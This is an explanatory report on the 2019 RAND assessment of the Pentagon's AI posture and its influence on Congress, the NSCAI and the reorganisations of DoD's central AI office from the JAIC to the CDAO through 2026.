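# The 2019 RAND report on the Pentagon's readiness for AI: reception and influence

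## What the RAND report examined and recommended

In December 2019 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, published an assessment of how ready the US Department of Defense (DoD) was to use artificial intelligence (AI). (Since September 2025 DoD has also used the name Department of War.) Congress had ordered a study of AI in its 2019 defence law, and the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) asked RAND to do it. In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) concluded that the department was poorly prepared in every area they examined, and made 11 recommendations. The first and largest concerned who in the Pentagon should have the power to drive the adoption of AI across the armed services.

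"Posture" in the title means how well placed DoD is to build or buy, test, field and sustain AI at scale. The researchers assumed that DoD should spread AI to its full potential across the department, rather than adopt a few useful tools. They took this assumption from the wording of the law and from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The RAND report contains no argument about whether the military should want that much AI.

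### The request from Congress

Congress ordered the study in Section 238(e) of the fiscal year 2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The act became law on 13 August 2018. Section 238 required the Secretary of Defense to name a senior official to coordinate AI across the department, and subsection (e) gave that official a year to study the field and report to the congressional defence committees. Congress wanted a review of the technology and of the department's "competitiveness" in it. It also wanted near-term recommendations on how to organise the department, find talent, use research, set data standards and work with other agencies, and on any legislation that might help.

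In December 2018 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, asked RAND for an independent assessment "in the spirit of" that subsection. The phrase left some room for interpretation, so on 11 January 2019 the researchers met the congressional staffers who had drafted the provision. The staffers wanted RAND to examine whether DoD was correctly set up to build and buy AI. They said they already had plenty of reports on AI technologies, though some "myth busting" would be welcome. They did not ask for a comparison with China, which the word "competitiveness" might suggest, although *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI efforts* (2018), a commentary on the new law from the think tank CNAS, had listed competition with China among the concerns behind the law's AI provisions.

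The RAND report does not rank DoD against any other military, so it is a poor source for claims about who was winning an AI race. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) write in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the study, that such comparisons were outside their mandate.

The JAIC sponsored the study and was its main subject. Patrick Shanahan, then Deputy Secretary of Defense (a different Shanahan), had created it by memorandum in June 2018, and DoD's AI strategy made it the "focal point" for spreading AI across the department. When RAND started work, the centre had a director, a deputy and a small staff, mostly officers on six-month loan from the services. It later ran a few projects of its own, such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance, and began a shared platform of data and tools called the Joint Common Foundation. Other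 parts of DoD were supposed to coordinate with it on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year. In 2022 a new office absorbed it.

The arrangement was slightly awkward because the JAIC, which commissioned the study, stood to gain most from its first recommendation. But Tarraf and colleagues criticised the JAIC's planning, and an outside reviewer, Frank Kendall, read the work along with three RAND colleagues. The JAIC told the team to leave ethical principles out of the study because the Defense Innovation Board was already drafting a set.

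### How the researchers worked

The team divided posture into six dimensions. "Organization" covers strategy, structure, money and who has authority over whom. "Advancement" is research, prototyping and testing, while "adoption" is buying and maintaining the technology and changing how people work so that they can use it. "Innovation" covers DoD's internal culture and how it brings in outsiders. The remaining two are data and talent. Little of this is specific to AI because the staffers had asked for a framework reusable for other technologies.

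Most of the evidence came from 102 interviews, each about an hour long. Of these, 59 were inside DoD, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine at universities. The industry group included Amazon, Microsoft, Lockheed Martin and McKinsey, as well as investment banks and hospitals. Hospitals are a useful comparison because, like DoD, they have long run a patchwork of computer systems from many contractors.

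Tarraf and colleagues added six historical case studies. Four covered DoD's past dealings with AI, software, cyber and unmanned aircraft. The others covered the offset strategy, which used better technology to counter larger Soviet forces, and Big Safari, an Air Force organisation known for buying quickly. The team also used program-level budget data to review DoD's spending on AI, but put the results in a non-public annex. This was the only quantitative part of the study, so outside readers can assess the researchers' conclusions about authority or data but cannot check those about spending.

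The interviews also have limits. To encourage frank talk, the researchers did not record them and promised not to attribute remarks. They worked from several hundred pages of notes, which they sorted by tagging passages in a software program. For each dimension, one person applied all the detailed tags. This avoided inconsistency between coders, as Tarraf and colleagues point out, but it also meant that nobody tested whether a second reader would have sorted the notes the same way. The team then used what it calls informed judgment to decide which points mattered, which popular opinions were mistaken, and which lessons from business would carry over to a military. For example, interviewees often confused testing AI with testing ordinary software, and the team overruled them. The researchers did not interview the national laboratories or the intelligence agencies, and their industry sample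 was narrower than they wanted.

The RAND report acknowledges in an appendix that DoD interviewees often agreed about the obstacles but often disagreed about the solutions, sometimes within the same organisation. Its diagnosis is therefore better supported than its recommendations.

Justin Grana, an economist, is sixth in the list of 24 authors. According to his July 2019 CV, he had been an associate economist at RAND since 2018, after a doctorate at American University on using game theory to detect cyberattacks. A speaker biography from NSI lists work on cyber deterrence, protecting machine-learning models from theft, and Army contracting data. Tarraf and colleagues include game theory among their team's specialities, but they do not credit any chapter, finding or recommendation to an individual.

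### The verdict

Tarraf and colleagues found DoD's posture "significantly challenged across all dimensions", despite "some positive signs". They gave no dimension a score, so readers have no starting figure for judging whether things have improved since 2019, even though the first complaint Tarraf and colleagues made about DoD's AI strategy was that it lacked baselines and metrics.

The report's central finding on organization was that the JAIC's powers did not match its job. The centre was supposed to synchronise AI work across the department. It could catalogue that work, but it could not direct anyone's investments or stop a project that went against the strategy. It also lacked a five-year plan, and the researchers could not establish whether it could submit its own multi-year budget requests. Many interviewees were unsure what the JAIC was for, and the team suspected that DoD was unsure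 too.

The services (then the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps), which control most of their own money and staff, had different priorities for AI. The Army's AI strategy concentrated on combat uses and the Air Force's on foundations and infrastructure. Because a captain, a fairly junior officer, co-led the Air Force's AI team, the researchers doubted that the service seriously meant to centralise anything.

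The report's bluntest finding was about verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E), the work of showing that a system meets its specification and does its task safely. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that the state of the art was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". For safety-critical control systems, engineers could attempt a mathematical proof, which tends to become unmanageable as systems grow, or run large numbers of simulations, which give results that are hard to ground in theory. Both methods can miss something important about the real world. Machine learning makes this work harder because the training data needs checking as well as the model, and two interviewees pointed out that the checks must start again whenever engineers retrain the model.

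Several people in industry suggested monitoring systems in real time instead. The researchers replied that this works only if operators can notice a fault early, tolerate its consequences and switch the system off, which may be unrealistic in battle. Pessimism about testing was common among technical staff. In 16 of the government interviews, people said that reliable methods did not exist. DoD shared this problem with everyone else who used AI.

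DoD systems often threw data away for lack of storage, and data owners were reluctant to share what remained. Some interviewees said that getting access could take most of a year and understanding the data another six months. The report gives the example of an Army database that records the number of tanks at a site without specifying whether it counts working tanks, tanks assigned to a unit or every tank there. Poor data had already slowed both the JAIC's maintenance project and Project Maven, which uses machine learning to help analysts review drone video.

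DoD could not count its AI specialists because there was no job category for them. They worked under other titles, such as operations researcher or program analyst. Officials disagreed about what an AI worker was. They also disagreed about whether DoD should develop AI itself or hire contractors, and that choice affects what kind of people it needs.

### How soon AI would spread

Tarraf and colleagues found no agreed definition of AI, so they declined to define it. They instead sorted its uses by how much control DoD has over the setting, how plentiful data and computing power are, how fast the system must respond, and how bad a failure would be. Enterprise AI, the easiest category, covers office functions such as personnel management or health records. Mission-support AI, in the middle, includes Project Maven. Operational AI is for combat, where the setting is hostile and a mistake may kill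 people.

RAND researchers forecast that enterprise AI could be in use at scale within five years, most mission-support AI in five to ten, and most operational AI after more than ten. Counting from 2019, that means about 2024, 2024 to 2029, and the 2030s. They assumed adequate investment from the start and called the forecast a rule of thumb.

Much of the report's reasoning rests on the weaknesses of deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress at the time. Its results were brittle, and a model built for one task rarely transferred to another. Commercial developers also optimised for the wrong things for military use. A commercial search tool is tuned for precision, the share of its results that are relevant. An analyst looking for missile launchers in satellite images cares more about recall, the share of all the launchers that the tool finds, and will accept false alarms to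 get it. A unit in the field may also lack the training data and the link to a distant data centre that a commercial system relies on.

The forecast dates refer to the spread of newer AI techniques across the department and do not imply that AI would stay out of combat until the 2030s. Tarraf and colleagues counted the existing Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems as operational AI, and they expected some newer systems to arrive early, perhaps in electronic warfare. In 15 government interviews, technical staff put the three classes in the same order as the forecast, while in three others they saw easy gains in all of them. The interviews give decent support for the order but much weaker support for the number of years, and the researchers warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict.

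### The 11 recommendations

Tarraf and colleagues made four strategic recommendations (S-1 to S-4), which would take a major effort or institutional change, and seven tactical ones (T-1 to T-7), which are narrower.

| No. | Who should act | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | DoD | Match authority and resources to the mission of scaling AI |
| T-1 | JAIC | Write a five-year road map with baselines and metrics |
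| T-2 | Each service's central AI office | Do the same for its own mandate |
| T-3 | JAIC, with senior research, acquisition, military and service leaders | Review all DoD investment in AI annually or biannually |
| T-4 | JAIC | Hold an annual or biannual technical workshop on DoD's AI programs |
| S-2 | DoD, with the JAIC coordinating | Advance the science and practice of VVT&E with industry and academia |
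| T-5 | All funded AI efforts | Include a budget for VVT&E |
| T-6 | All DoD agencies | Connect AI researchers, developers and operators |
| S-3 | DoD | Treat data as a critical resource; collect, curate, share and protect them |
| T-7 | Chief data officer | Offer selected data sets to the wider AI community |
| S-4 | DoD | Embrace "permeability" and some openness to gain access to AI talent |

"Permeability" means letting people move between active duty, the reserves, civilian posts and outside jobs without harming their careers. The team had heard from industry that AI specialists expect to change roles or employers every two to four years, and thought DoD should plan for this.

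Some of the recommendations are much easier to check later than others. It is easy to tell whether an AI project has a budget line for testing, but S-3 and S-4 are so broad that almost any subsequent policy on data or hiring would fit them. T-7 is weaker than it appears in the table, because in the main text the chief data officer need only "consider" releasing data.

Tarraf and colleagues considered "scale AI" too vague an aim for a five-year plan. With recommendation T-1, they advised the JAIC to concentrate on enterprise AI first and build the data systems and habits that combat uses would need later. They conceded that this was less exciting, but thought it was more likely to succeed.

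### Two ways to give the JAIC more weight

Breaking Defense (2019) treated strengthening the JAIC as the central recommendation. S-1 supports this reading, but its two options differ a lot in how much power they would shift.

Option 1 would raise the JAIC's standing and give it authority over the services in budget and workforce matters, so its director would not have to rely on requests. The option would probably need help from Congress, and Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged that it went against recent history. In a reform that took effect in February 2018, Congress had broken up the Pentagon's central acquisition office and returned much of its authority to the services. Option 1 would have reversed that change, at least for AI, after less than two years.

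Option 2 works within the existing structure. The JAIC director would chair a council with one AI leader from each service. Each service would also create or strengthen a central AI office with enough authority to spread AI within the service and coordinate with the JAIC. DoD could do this without Congress. The JAIC would still have no power to command the services, so any real dispute would have to go to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who has that power.

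For that reason, the researchers attached a further condition to both options. The JAIC director should get a hearing at least once a year at the Deputy's Management Action Group, where the Deputy Secretary and the department's top civilian and military leaders deal with money and management. Option 2 depends mostly on this hearing, since it is where the director would ask the Deputy Secretary to overrule a service.

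The case for centralising comes mainly from the industry interviews, backed by some management research. Companies that had spread AI successfully tended to start with a core team and firm support from senior leaders, and one interviewee thought that decentralising too early would have hurt. This may apply less well to the Pentagon, because a Secretary of Defense cannot reorganise the Army as freely as a chief executive can reorganise a company. Tarraf and colleagues granted that DoD, with its historically independent services, resembles a conglomerate more than a single large firm. They offered Option 2 partly for that reason, and said that other structures might work too. They also expected the JAIC's central role to fade once AI was well established across the department, though probably not for ten years or more.

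If neither option proved practical, the RAND report described a more modest course, in which the JAIC would set policy and standards and develop centres of excellence and best practice. According to the report, these functions were likely to be necessary for scaling AI but unlikely to be enough for rapid progress. DoD might still make meaningful progress, but more slowly.

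## First reactions, the National Security Commission on AI and the 2021 defence law

The Pentagon welcomed the RAND report but did not commit to any of its recommendations. In a press statement carried by MeriTalk, chief information officer Dana Deasy called it a "thorough and thoughtful critique". Deasy, who oversaw the JAIC and was Jack Shanahan's boss, said DoD would consider the report alongside recent work by the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress had created NSCAI, a temporary bipartisan body of 15 members, in the same 2019 law that ordered the RAND study. NSCAI had a much wider remit than RAND and far more visible influence on Congress in 2020.

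JAIC spokesperson Arlo Abrahamson told MeriTalk that DoD had "not been standing still" since it commissioned the study, and that the department and Congress had arrived at some of the same conclusions. Agencies often say this about critical reports, so it is weak evidence that the changes were already under way, but at least one was. In October 2019, two months before publication, Deputy Secretary David Norquist had made the JAIC's director the senior official for coordinating AI, a post that Congress had required in 2018. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* pointed out that the director could still only offer the services guidance and had no control over their AI spending.

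Shanahan had said in September that 2020 would be a "breakout year" for getting AI into use, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*. He pointed to the JAIC's growth from $93 million in initial funding to a request of $268 million for fiscal 2020. Danielle Tarraf, the RAND report's lead author, told the press that the JAIC lacked the authorities and resources it needed. The report's written finding about money was narrower. Tarraf and colleagues had no basis for judging whether the JAIC's budget was big enough, and were mainly worried that it had no multi-year funding commitment.

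### How the press read it

Most of the trade press took the report to mean that the Pentagon had no coherent AI strategy and that the JAIC was too weak to do its job. C4ISRNET opened with the lack of a strategy, and Defense Daily put it in its headline, *Pentagon Lacking ‘Coherent Strategy’ For AI Development, Report Says*. Inside Defense followed the text more closely, reporting that the strategy lacked clear goals and metrics.

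The reading of the JAIC is accurate, but "no coherent strategy" overstates what RAND found. Tarraf and colleagues called DoD's strategy far-reaching and its vision ambitious, but complained that nobody could measure progress towards either.

The coverage also contained smaller errors. Tadjdeh, in *Defense Department's AI Posture 'Challenged'*, counted significant problems in five of the six dimensions and left out innovation. The RAND report's summary does not single out innovation, but the main text describes short research projects, inflexible funding and trouble contracting with startups. C4ISRNET wrote that both RAND and the think tank CNAS, in a paper released at about the same time, had set out what rivals would gain if the United States fell behind, but that was not the subject of RAND's report.

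Breaking Defense mistakenly gave $15 million as the only public figure in the RAND report for AI-specific activity, and calculated that this was 0.002 percent of the defence budget. The $15 million is the annual cost above which a single AI initiative must be coordinated with the JAIC, whose own budget request for 2020 was about 18 times as large. Breaking Defense was right that there was no public total, partly because DoD's accounts do not separate out AI when it is a small part of a larger system.

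### The sponsorship objection

Breaking Defense also found it unsurprising that a study commissioned by the JAIC recommended giving the JAIC more power. Congress had not said who should write the report, so Shanahan chose RAND. The article praised RAND's independence and scholarship, but added that RAND was not known for challenging the premises of the questions DoD asks.

There is fairly good evidence that RAND did not shade its findings to please the sponsor. Much of the case for centralising AI came from companies with nothing obvious to gain from a stronger JAIC. In the firms that had managed to spread AI, senior leaders had ordered the change, usually set up a central team, and paid for it over several years. Tarraf and colleagues also found support for the role of senior leaders in research on how organisations change. They reported that opinion across DoD was divided about the JAIC's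 choice of projects, and suggested that a review of its performance might be due after its first five-year plan. Option 1 would have given the JAIC budget and workforce authority over the services. They acknowledged the main objection to it, that Congress had just moved power in the opposite direction, and offered an alternative that left the services in control.

The industry interviews only partly support Option 1. They support having a central AI team, but provide much less evidence on whether it needs the power to overrule an armed service. Some of the companies already had AI work scattered across the business when they created a central team to organise their response, keep knowledge in one place, avoid duplicated work and attract talent. A JAIC with no authority over anyone else's budget could do most of that.

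Frank Kendall's role as outside reviewer is only modestly reassuring. He did not work for RAND, but he had led the Pentagon's central acquisition office until January 2017, about a year before Congress broke it up. He knew better than almost anyone how the Pentagon and the services divide power over purchasing, but he may also have been more sympathetic to central authority than a former service chief.

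The complaint about premises is harder to answer. Tarraf and colleagues assumed that the JAIC was the centre of DoD's AI effort, that it would remain so for years, and that it had to be able to carry out every role it had been given. From those assumptions, it follows almost automatically that the JAIC needed more power. But a smaller mission could also have fixed the mismatch between its mission and its authority. The RAND report describes this more modest course in one paragraph but does not develop it into an option. So the sponsor probably did not dictate the answer, but the study took much of the sponsor's mission for granted.

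### The fiscal 2021 defence law

Breaking Defense predicted that Congress would at least consider strengthening the JAIC in its next defence bill. Congress strengthened the centre in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which became law on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto. Three sections of the act gave the JAIC a higher position, outside advisers and some purchasing authority.

Section 232 moved the JAIC from the chief information officer's organisation to directly under the Deputy Secretary of Defense. This partly resembles RAND's Option 2, which relied on the Deputy Secretary to settle disputes with the services and would have given the JAIC's director a hearing at least once a year. Reporting to the Deputy Secretary should give the director much more access than that.

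However, RAND had not recommended the new reporting line. It appears in the RAND report as one of several ideas from interviewees, who disagreed about what the JAIC should be. Some saw it as a store of information and best practice, some as a centre of excellence with a few specific tasks, and some as an agency answering to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. Industry interviewees were also divided about reporting lines. Some thought change worked best when the core AI team reported to the chief executive, while others thought it mattered more whether the team's leader had vision.

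Section 233 gave the JAIC a board of advisers from universities and the private sector, who could offer technical and strategic advice but could not commit a military service to anything. RAND had instead proposed a council of AI leaders from the services, meeting under the JAIC's director. They could have told the director what the Army or Navy was planning and taken decisions back to their own organisations.

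Section 808 let the JAIC's director buy AI technology and services directly, with up to $75 million a year for new contracts. This addressed the slow purchasing that many of RAND's interviewees had complained about, though it was not part of S-1. The financial problem RAND had emphasised was the JAIC's lack of guaranteed funding over several years, and Section 808 did not fix that.

Congress raised the JAIC's standing without giving it the authority that RAND thought should go with it. None of the three sections gave the JAIC control over the services' budgets or staff, which was the main feature of Option 1. Under the new law, the Army could still fund an AI project that the JAIC considered a mistake, and the director would still have to ask the Deputy Secretary to intervene.

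### Who persuaded Congress

The best public evidence of where these ideas came from is a hearing on 17 September 2020, after the House and Senate had each produced a version of the bill. A House subcommittee questioned four NSCAI commissioners, including the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google), and its vice chairman, Robert Work (a former Deputy Secretary of Defense).

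In the House Armed Services Committee transcript *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), subcommittee chairman James Langevin credits NSCAI's first-quarter recommendations for a package of 11 provisions in the House bill, most of them about the AI workforce. Langevin had sponsored the 11 amendments with Elise Stefanik, the subcommittee's senior Republican, who had introduced legislation in 2018 to create a national security commission on AI.

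Chrissy Houlahan, another member, asked directly about the JAIC. NSCAI wanted the centre to report to the Secretary of Defense, who could delegate the job to the Deputy. Houlahan said the House had stepped in because DoD could make this change without a new law but had not done so, and she asked why. Work replied that the JAIC was now working well under Deasy and that DoD was probably happy with its progress, but that the commission wanted the change made as soon as possible.

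Nobody mentioned the RAND study during the hearing or in the written answers that followed. The hearing was about NSCAI, so the omission alone does not prove much. But there was at least one obvious opportunity to bring up the study, when Elissa Slotkin asked what structural change would stop the services from making their own decisions about new technology with only a "notional" sign-off from above. This was the problem S-1 was meant to address, and Work answered entirely with NSCAI's proposals.

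RAND could still have influenced the commission indirectly. RAND interviewed NSCAI, among other organisations, in 2019, so each had a chance to hear the other's thinking. NSCAI published its interim report on 4 November 2019, six weeks before the RAND report came out. Tarraf and colleagues cited the interim report and described their own work as informed by such efforts but largely independent of them.

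RAND and NSCAI also both drew on the Defense Innovation Board, which had called for a centralised, well-resourced AI organisation before the JAIC existed. Tarraf and colleagues used that recommendation to argue for a stronger JAIC. Schmidt chaired the board when it made the recommendation, and was still its chair when he began leading NSCAI's work in 2019. RAND and NSCAI's agreement that AI needed strong central leadership therefore came partly from the board's earlier advice.

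NSCAI was also much better placed than RAND to get its ideas into a bill. It issued recommendations every quarter, and Schmidt told the subcommittee that commissioners had worked with members and their staff to make the recommendations specific. Stefanik thanked the commission's staff director for working closely with her team. RAND delivered a single report, and on the JAIC it gave Congress a choice between a large transfer of power and a set of changes that needed no legislation. A member looking for an amendment to sponsor would have found NSCAI's proposal easier to use.

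RAND did not publicly claim to have shaped the law. Its short summary of the study, published on 26 January 2021, repeats the finding that the JAIC lacked the authority it needed and does not mention the new act. The finding was still correct about the JAIC's authority over the services.

### Where NSCAI went further

RAND and NSCAI both thought that AI would spread through DoD only with a strong push from the top. Work told the subcommittee that the services should be free to experiment, but that their experiments would not produce a broad transformation without that push. NSCAI proposed a steering group to decide how new technologies should fit together. It would include the Deputy Secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's head of research, and the second-ranking official in the office that oversees US intelligence. The council in RAND's Option 2 would have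 been narrower, with members only from the JAIC and the services.

RAND and Work disagreed somewhat about what the JAIC should do first. RAND wanted it to start with office functions, where the technology was most mature, and warned that this would require close cooperation with the people in charge of data and computing. Work considered combat uses more important than business ones. He wanted the chief information officer to manage cloud computing and other infrastructure so that the JAIC could concentrate on applications. Moving the JAIC out of the chief information officer's organisation makes more sense on Work's view than on RAND's.

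NSCAI also gave Congress a reason to hurry. Schmidt said that China had gone from a "near peer" in AI to a peer, perhaps a year or two behind. RAND had deliberately left out a comparison with China. NSCAI's final report, in March 2021, called for DoD to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and supplied draft legislation. The commission used "AI-ready" to mean having the foundations in place, including shared digital infrastructure and a trained workforce. The target is therefore compatible with RAND's forecast that most combat uses would take more than ten years to spread.

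The commission and RAND agreed most closely on talent. Commissioner José-Marie Griffiths, whose team had interviewed more than 150 experts, said the government had no way of knowing which of its employees had AI skills. RAND had found the same problem in DoD. Griffiths also wanted to separate AI jobs from cyber jobs, and RAND had noticed that some officials treated the two as interchangeable.

NSCAI mostly added detail. RAND had recommended "permeability" between military, civilian and outside jobs. NSCAI proposed ways for universities to lend staff to government laboratories, more exchanges with technology companies, and a reserve corps of technologists who would work for the government 38 days a year. It also proposed a Digital Service Academy whose graduates would owe the government five years of civilian service. Congress can vote on a reserve corps or an academy, but RAND's recommendation,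 S-4, would have needed a good deal of work before it could become law.

Work suggested giving the JAIC and the chief data officer the power to declassify data needed to train AI. As Deputy Secretary, he had learned from Jack Shanahan that Project Maven could not use the drone video it needed because the video was classified as secret. Work said declassifying it turned out to be easy and did not harm security. RAND's interviewees had also complained about excessive classification, but neither of the report's data recommendations proposed such a power.

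Testing received far less attention at the hearing than in RAND's report. It came up mainly when Anthony Brown asked about racial and gender bias, and Griffiths replied that developers should test their algorithms in many scenarios. NSCAI's final report gave testing more space, in a chapter on how to establish "justified confidence" in AI systems. But in September 2020 the subcommittee was more interested in what AI could already do. Stefanik described a simulated dogfight in which an algorithm had beaten an experienced Air Force pilot. Tarraf and colleagues had warned DoD to be realistic about how long it takes to get from such a demonstration to widespread use.

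## From the Joint AI Center to the Chief Digital and AI Office

In 2022, little more than two years after RAND had recommended giving the JAIC more power, DoD merged it into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks created the CDAO in a memorandum of 8 December 2021, and it started work on 1 February 2022. It also absorbed the Chief Data Officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists cited in RAND's interviews as proof that DoD could attract top talent on lower pay. From the Comptroller, DoD's chief financial officer, it took over a data platform called Advana.

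The law required the Chief Data Officer to report through the chief information officer, so Hicks kept that reporting line and asked the CDAO to draft a change to the law. By November 2024 the head of the CDAO was also the Chief Data Officer.

Hicks wrote that DoD had made "significant strides" with data and AI but needed "stronger alignment and synchronization". John Sherman, the office's first acting head, gave a similar reason for the merger in The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion*, saying it would connect the work from data collection through to advanced analytics.

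Hicks's two founding memoranda, which DoD published together as *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), do not mention RAND, but short orders of this kind rarely cite studies. The stated reasons for the new office are better evidence of whether RAND influenced it. Hicks and Sherman mostly talked about bringing scattered offices together, while RAND's main complaint was that the JAIC had too little authority for its job. RAND thought bad data was holding AI back, but it did not suggest merging the data and AI offices.

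### What the office could control

The CDAO inherited a right of access to all DoD data, the JAIC's authority to buy AI directly, and special hiring powers. It could also ask other parts of the Pentagon to waive internal rules that hindered digital projects, and those parts had to reply by a deadline.

The Chief Digital and AI Office had much less say over money and people. Under a companion memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), the Comptroller continued to build budgets and the personnel chief continued to manage talent. The chief information officer kept cloud computing and networks, much as Robert Work of NSCAI had wanted.

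Hicks asked for a draft charter by 1 June 2022. The charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), took effect on 18 November 2024 and cancelled the founding memoranda, under which the office had operated for almost three years. RAND had found that many people were unsure of the JAIC's purpose, and the delay cannot have made its successor's purpose clearer.

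The charter let the head of the CDAO make policy for the whole department, but policies that assigned duties to service officials had to go through the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The office's only role in other organisations' budgets was to "inform" the chief information officer, who certifies their spending on information technology. It directly controlled only its own staff and purchasing executive. A broad clause delegated the Secretary of Defense's authority to the head of the office, but only for the duties the charter assigned, which did not include the services' budgets.

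The CDAO therefore never had the budget and workforce authority over the services that RAND's Option 1 would have given the JAIC. It was closer to Option 2, which called for a council and a strong central AI office inside every service. The charter set up a CDAO Council, resembling the one RAND proposed, to oversee data and settle problems with AI adoption. But it did not reserve a seat on the council for each service or require each service to have a central AI office.

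### Did the merger follow RAND's advice?

RAND had expected DoD to need the JAIC's central role for ten years or more. The JAIC lasted less than four years, and AI was not well established across the department by 2022. DoD also did not wait for the review that RAND had suggested after the centre's first five-year plan.

The merger can be read as fulfilling the advice under a different name. The central office survived, grew, and gained control of data staff and platforms. That control matters because Tarraf and colleagues had found that poor data was a primary barrier to the JAIC's own maintenance project. But the merger did not move the office up the reporting line, because the fiscal 2021 defence law had already placed the JAIC under the Deputy Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) nevertheless describes a promotion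 from the chief information officer to the Deputy Secretary.

The other reading is that DoD had concluded that the JAIC was failing. Hicks did not say so, but she justified the new office by saying that DoD needed more synchronisation, and synchronising AI work across the department was the JAIC's job. She was at least admitting that the JAIC had not finished that job.

The two readings are compatible. RAND had warned that the JAIC would find it very hard to succeed without more authority, so a disappointing JAIC would support RAND's diagnosis. DoD's response only partly matched RAND's recommendations. It gave the central office more functions but did not solve the harder problem of the services controlling their own money.

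### Demotion in 2025, new powers in 2026

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise* reported that Michael's office gained "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO. Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy, three months to propose changes to the CDAO's charter, and 120 days to recommend a future for Advana and the Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting platform.

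Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, told Breaking Defense that the forces would take the move as a sign that AI was not a priority (*Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, 2025). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, said the move could work if AI had already gained enough momentum inside the services, but called it risky. A third former official saw some merit in the move if it meant AI was becoming a normal part of the department's business. DoD argued that the move would connect the laboratory to the battlefield without adding new layers of review.

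The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion", which seems right. It drew a comparison with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military. That unit had also reported to Research and Engineering, and senior officials reportedly said the arrangement reduced its influence. Congress later ordered its director to report directly to the Secretary. RAND's Option 2 depended on the director of the central AI office being able to take disputes to the Deputy Secretary, but after August 2025 another official was between them.

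Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave the demoted office some new powers. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, dated 9 January 2026, aims to make the military "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). It has seven "Pace-Setting Projects", ranging from drone swarms to office software, and the CDAO supports all of them.

The most important change concerned data. The JAIC could not give other organisations orders, but the CDAO could now direct them to release any DoD data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules. Anyone who refused had seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who could settle the matter or take it to the Deputy Secretary.

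Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by law. Because Michael's office runs the board, much of the new authority belongs to Research and Engineering rather than the CDAO. Central authority over AI has grown since 2019, especially over data and internal rules, but the CDAO holds only part of it and no longer reports directly to the Deputy Secretary. The strategy did not transfer the services' budgets to either office.

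Hegseth's strategy also partly rejects RAND's case for central direction. Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", Hegseth argued that small competing teams had made American companies the leaders in AI. RAND had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from industry, probably because it studied how large organisations had spread AI through their existing operations, while Hegseth was describing the companies that invent it. DoD mostly faces the problem RAND studied, so RAND's comparison fits it better, although competition may well be a good way to find out which tools are worth spreading.

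In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. DoD therefore renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, and Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the office's programs would continue without interruption. The office's website stopped listing anyone below the two top officials. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, and cited an anonymous source who described several senior posts as vacant.

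Other technology leaders have meanwhile moved closer to the Secretary in the chain of command. A source quoted in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026) said that both the new head of DIU and the previous one, who left to help steer an effort called AutoWarCom, would report directly to Hegseth.

### Road maps and spending reviews

DoD was slow to act on RAND's calls for five-year road maps from the JAIC (T-1) and the services' AI offices (T-2), and for regular reviews of all its spending on AI (T-3). In March 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DoD's AI strategies still lacked some elements of a complete strategy. It also found that DoD had no overall plan for producing a full and reliable inventory of its AI activities, without which a spending review is hard to do. In November 2023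 the CDAO produced a new strategy that, according to the Department of the Air Force, unified DoD's earlier guidance on data, analytics and AI.

The 2026 strategy is much more specific about measurement, requiring the CDAO to track how quickly the seven projects deploy AI, how much people use the systems, and how they affect missions. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that the office had 30 days to define the speed metrics and would then report at least monthly. Each project's intended users also had to carry out a first demonstration within six months.

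This meets part of T-1. Tarraf and colleagues had asked for metrics on adoption and impact as well as on the technology, and for one-year goals that would produce quick wins within a five-year plan. They also wanted a baseline to measure from. Hegseth's strategy concentrates on fiscal 2026 and sets no baseline. Emphasising speed is also risky, because a team can deploy a system quickly without making anybody better at their job. The measures of mission impact therefore matter more, but they are harder to design.

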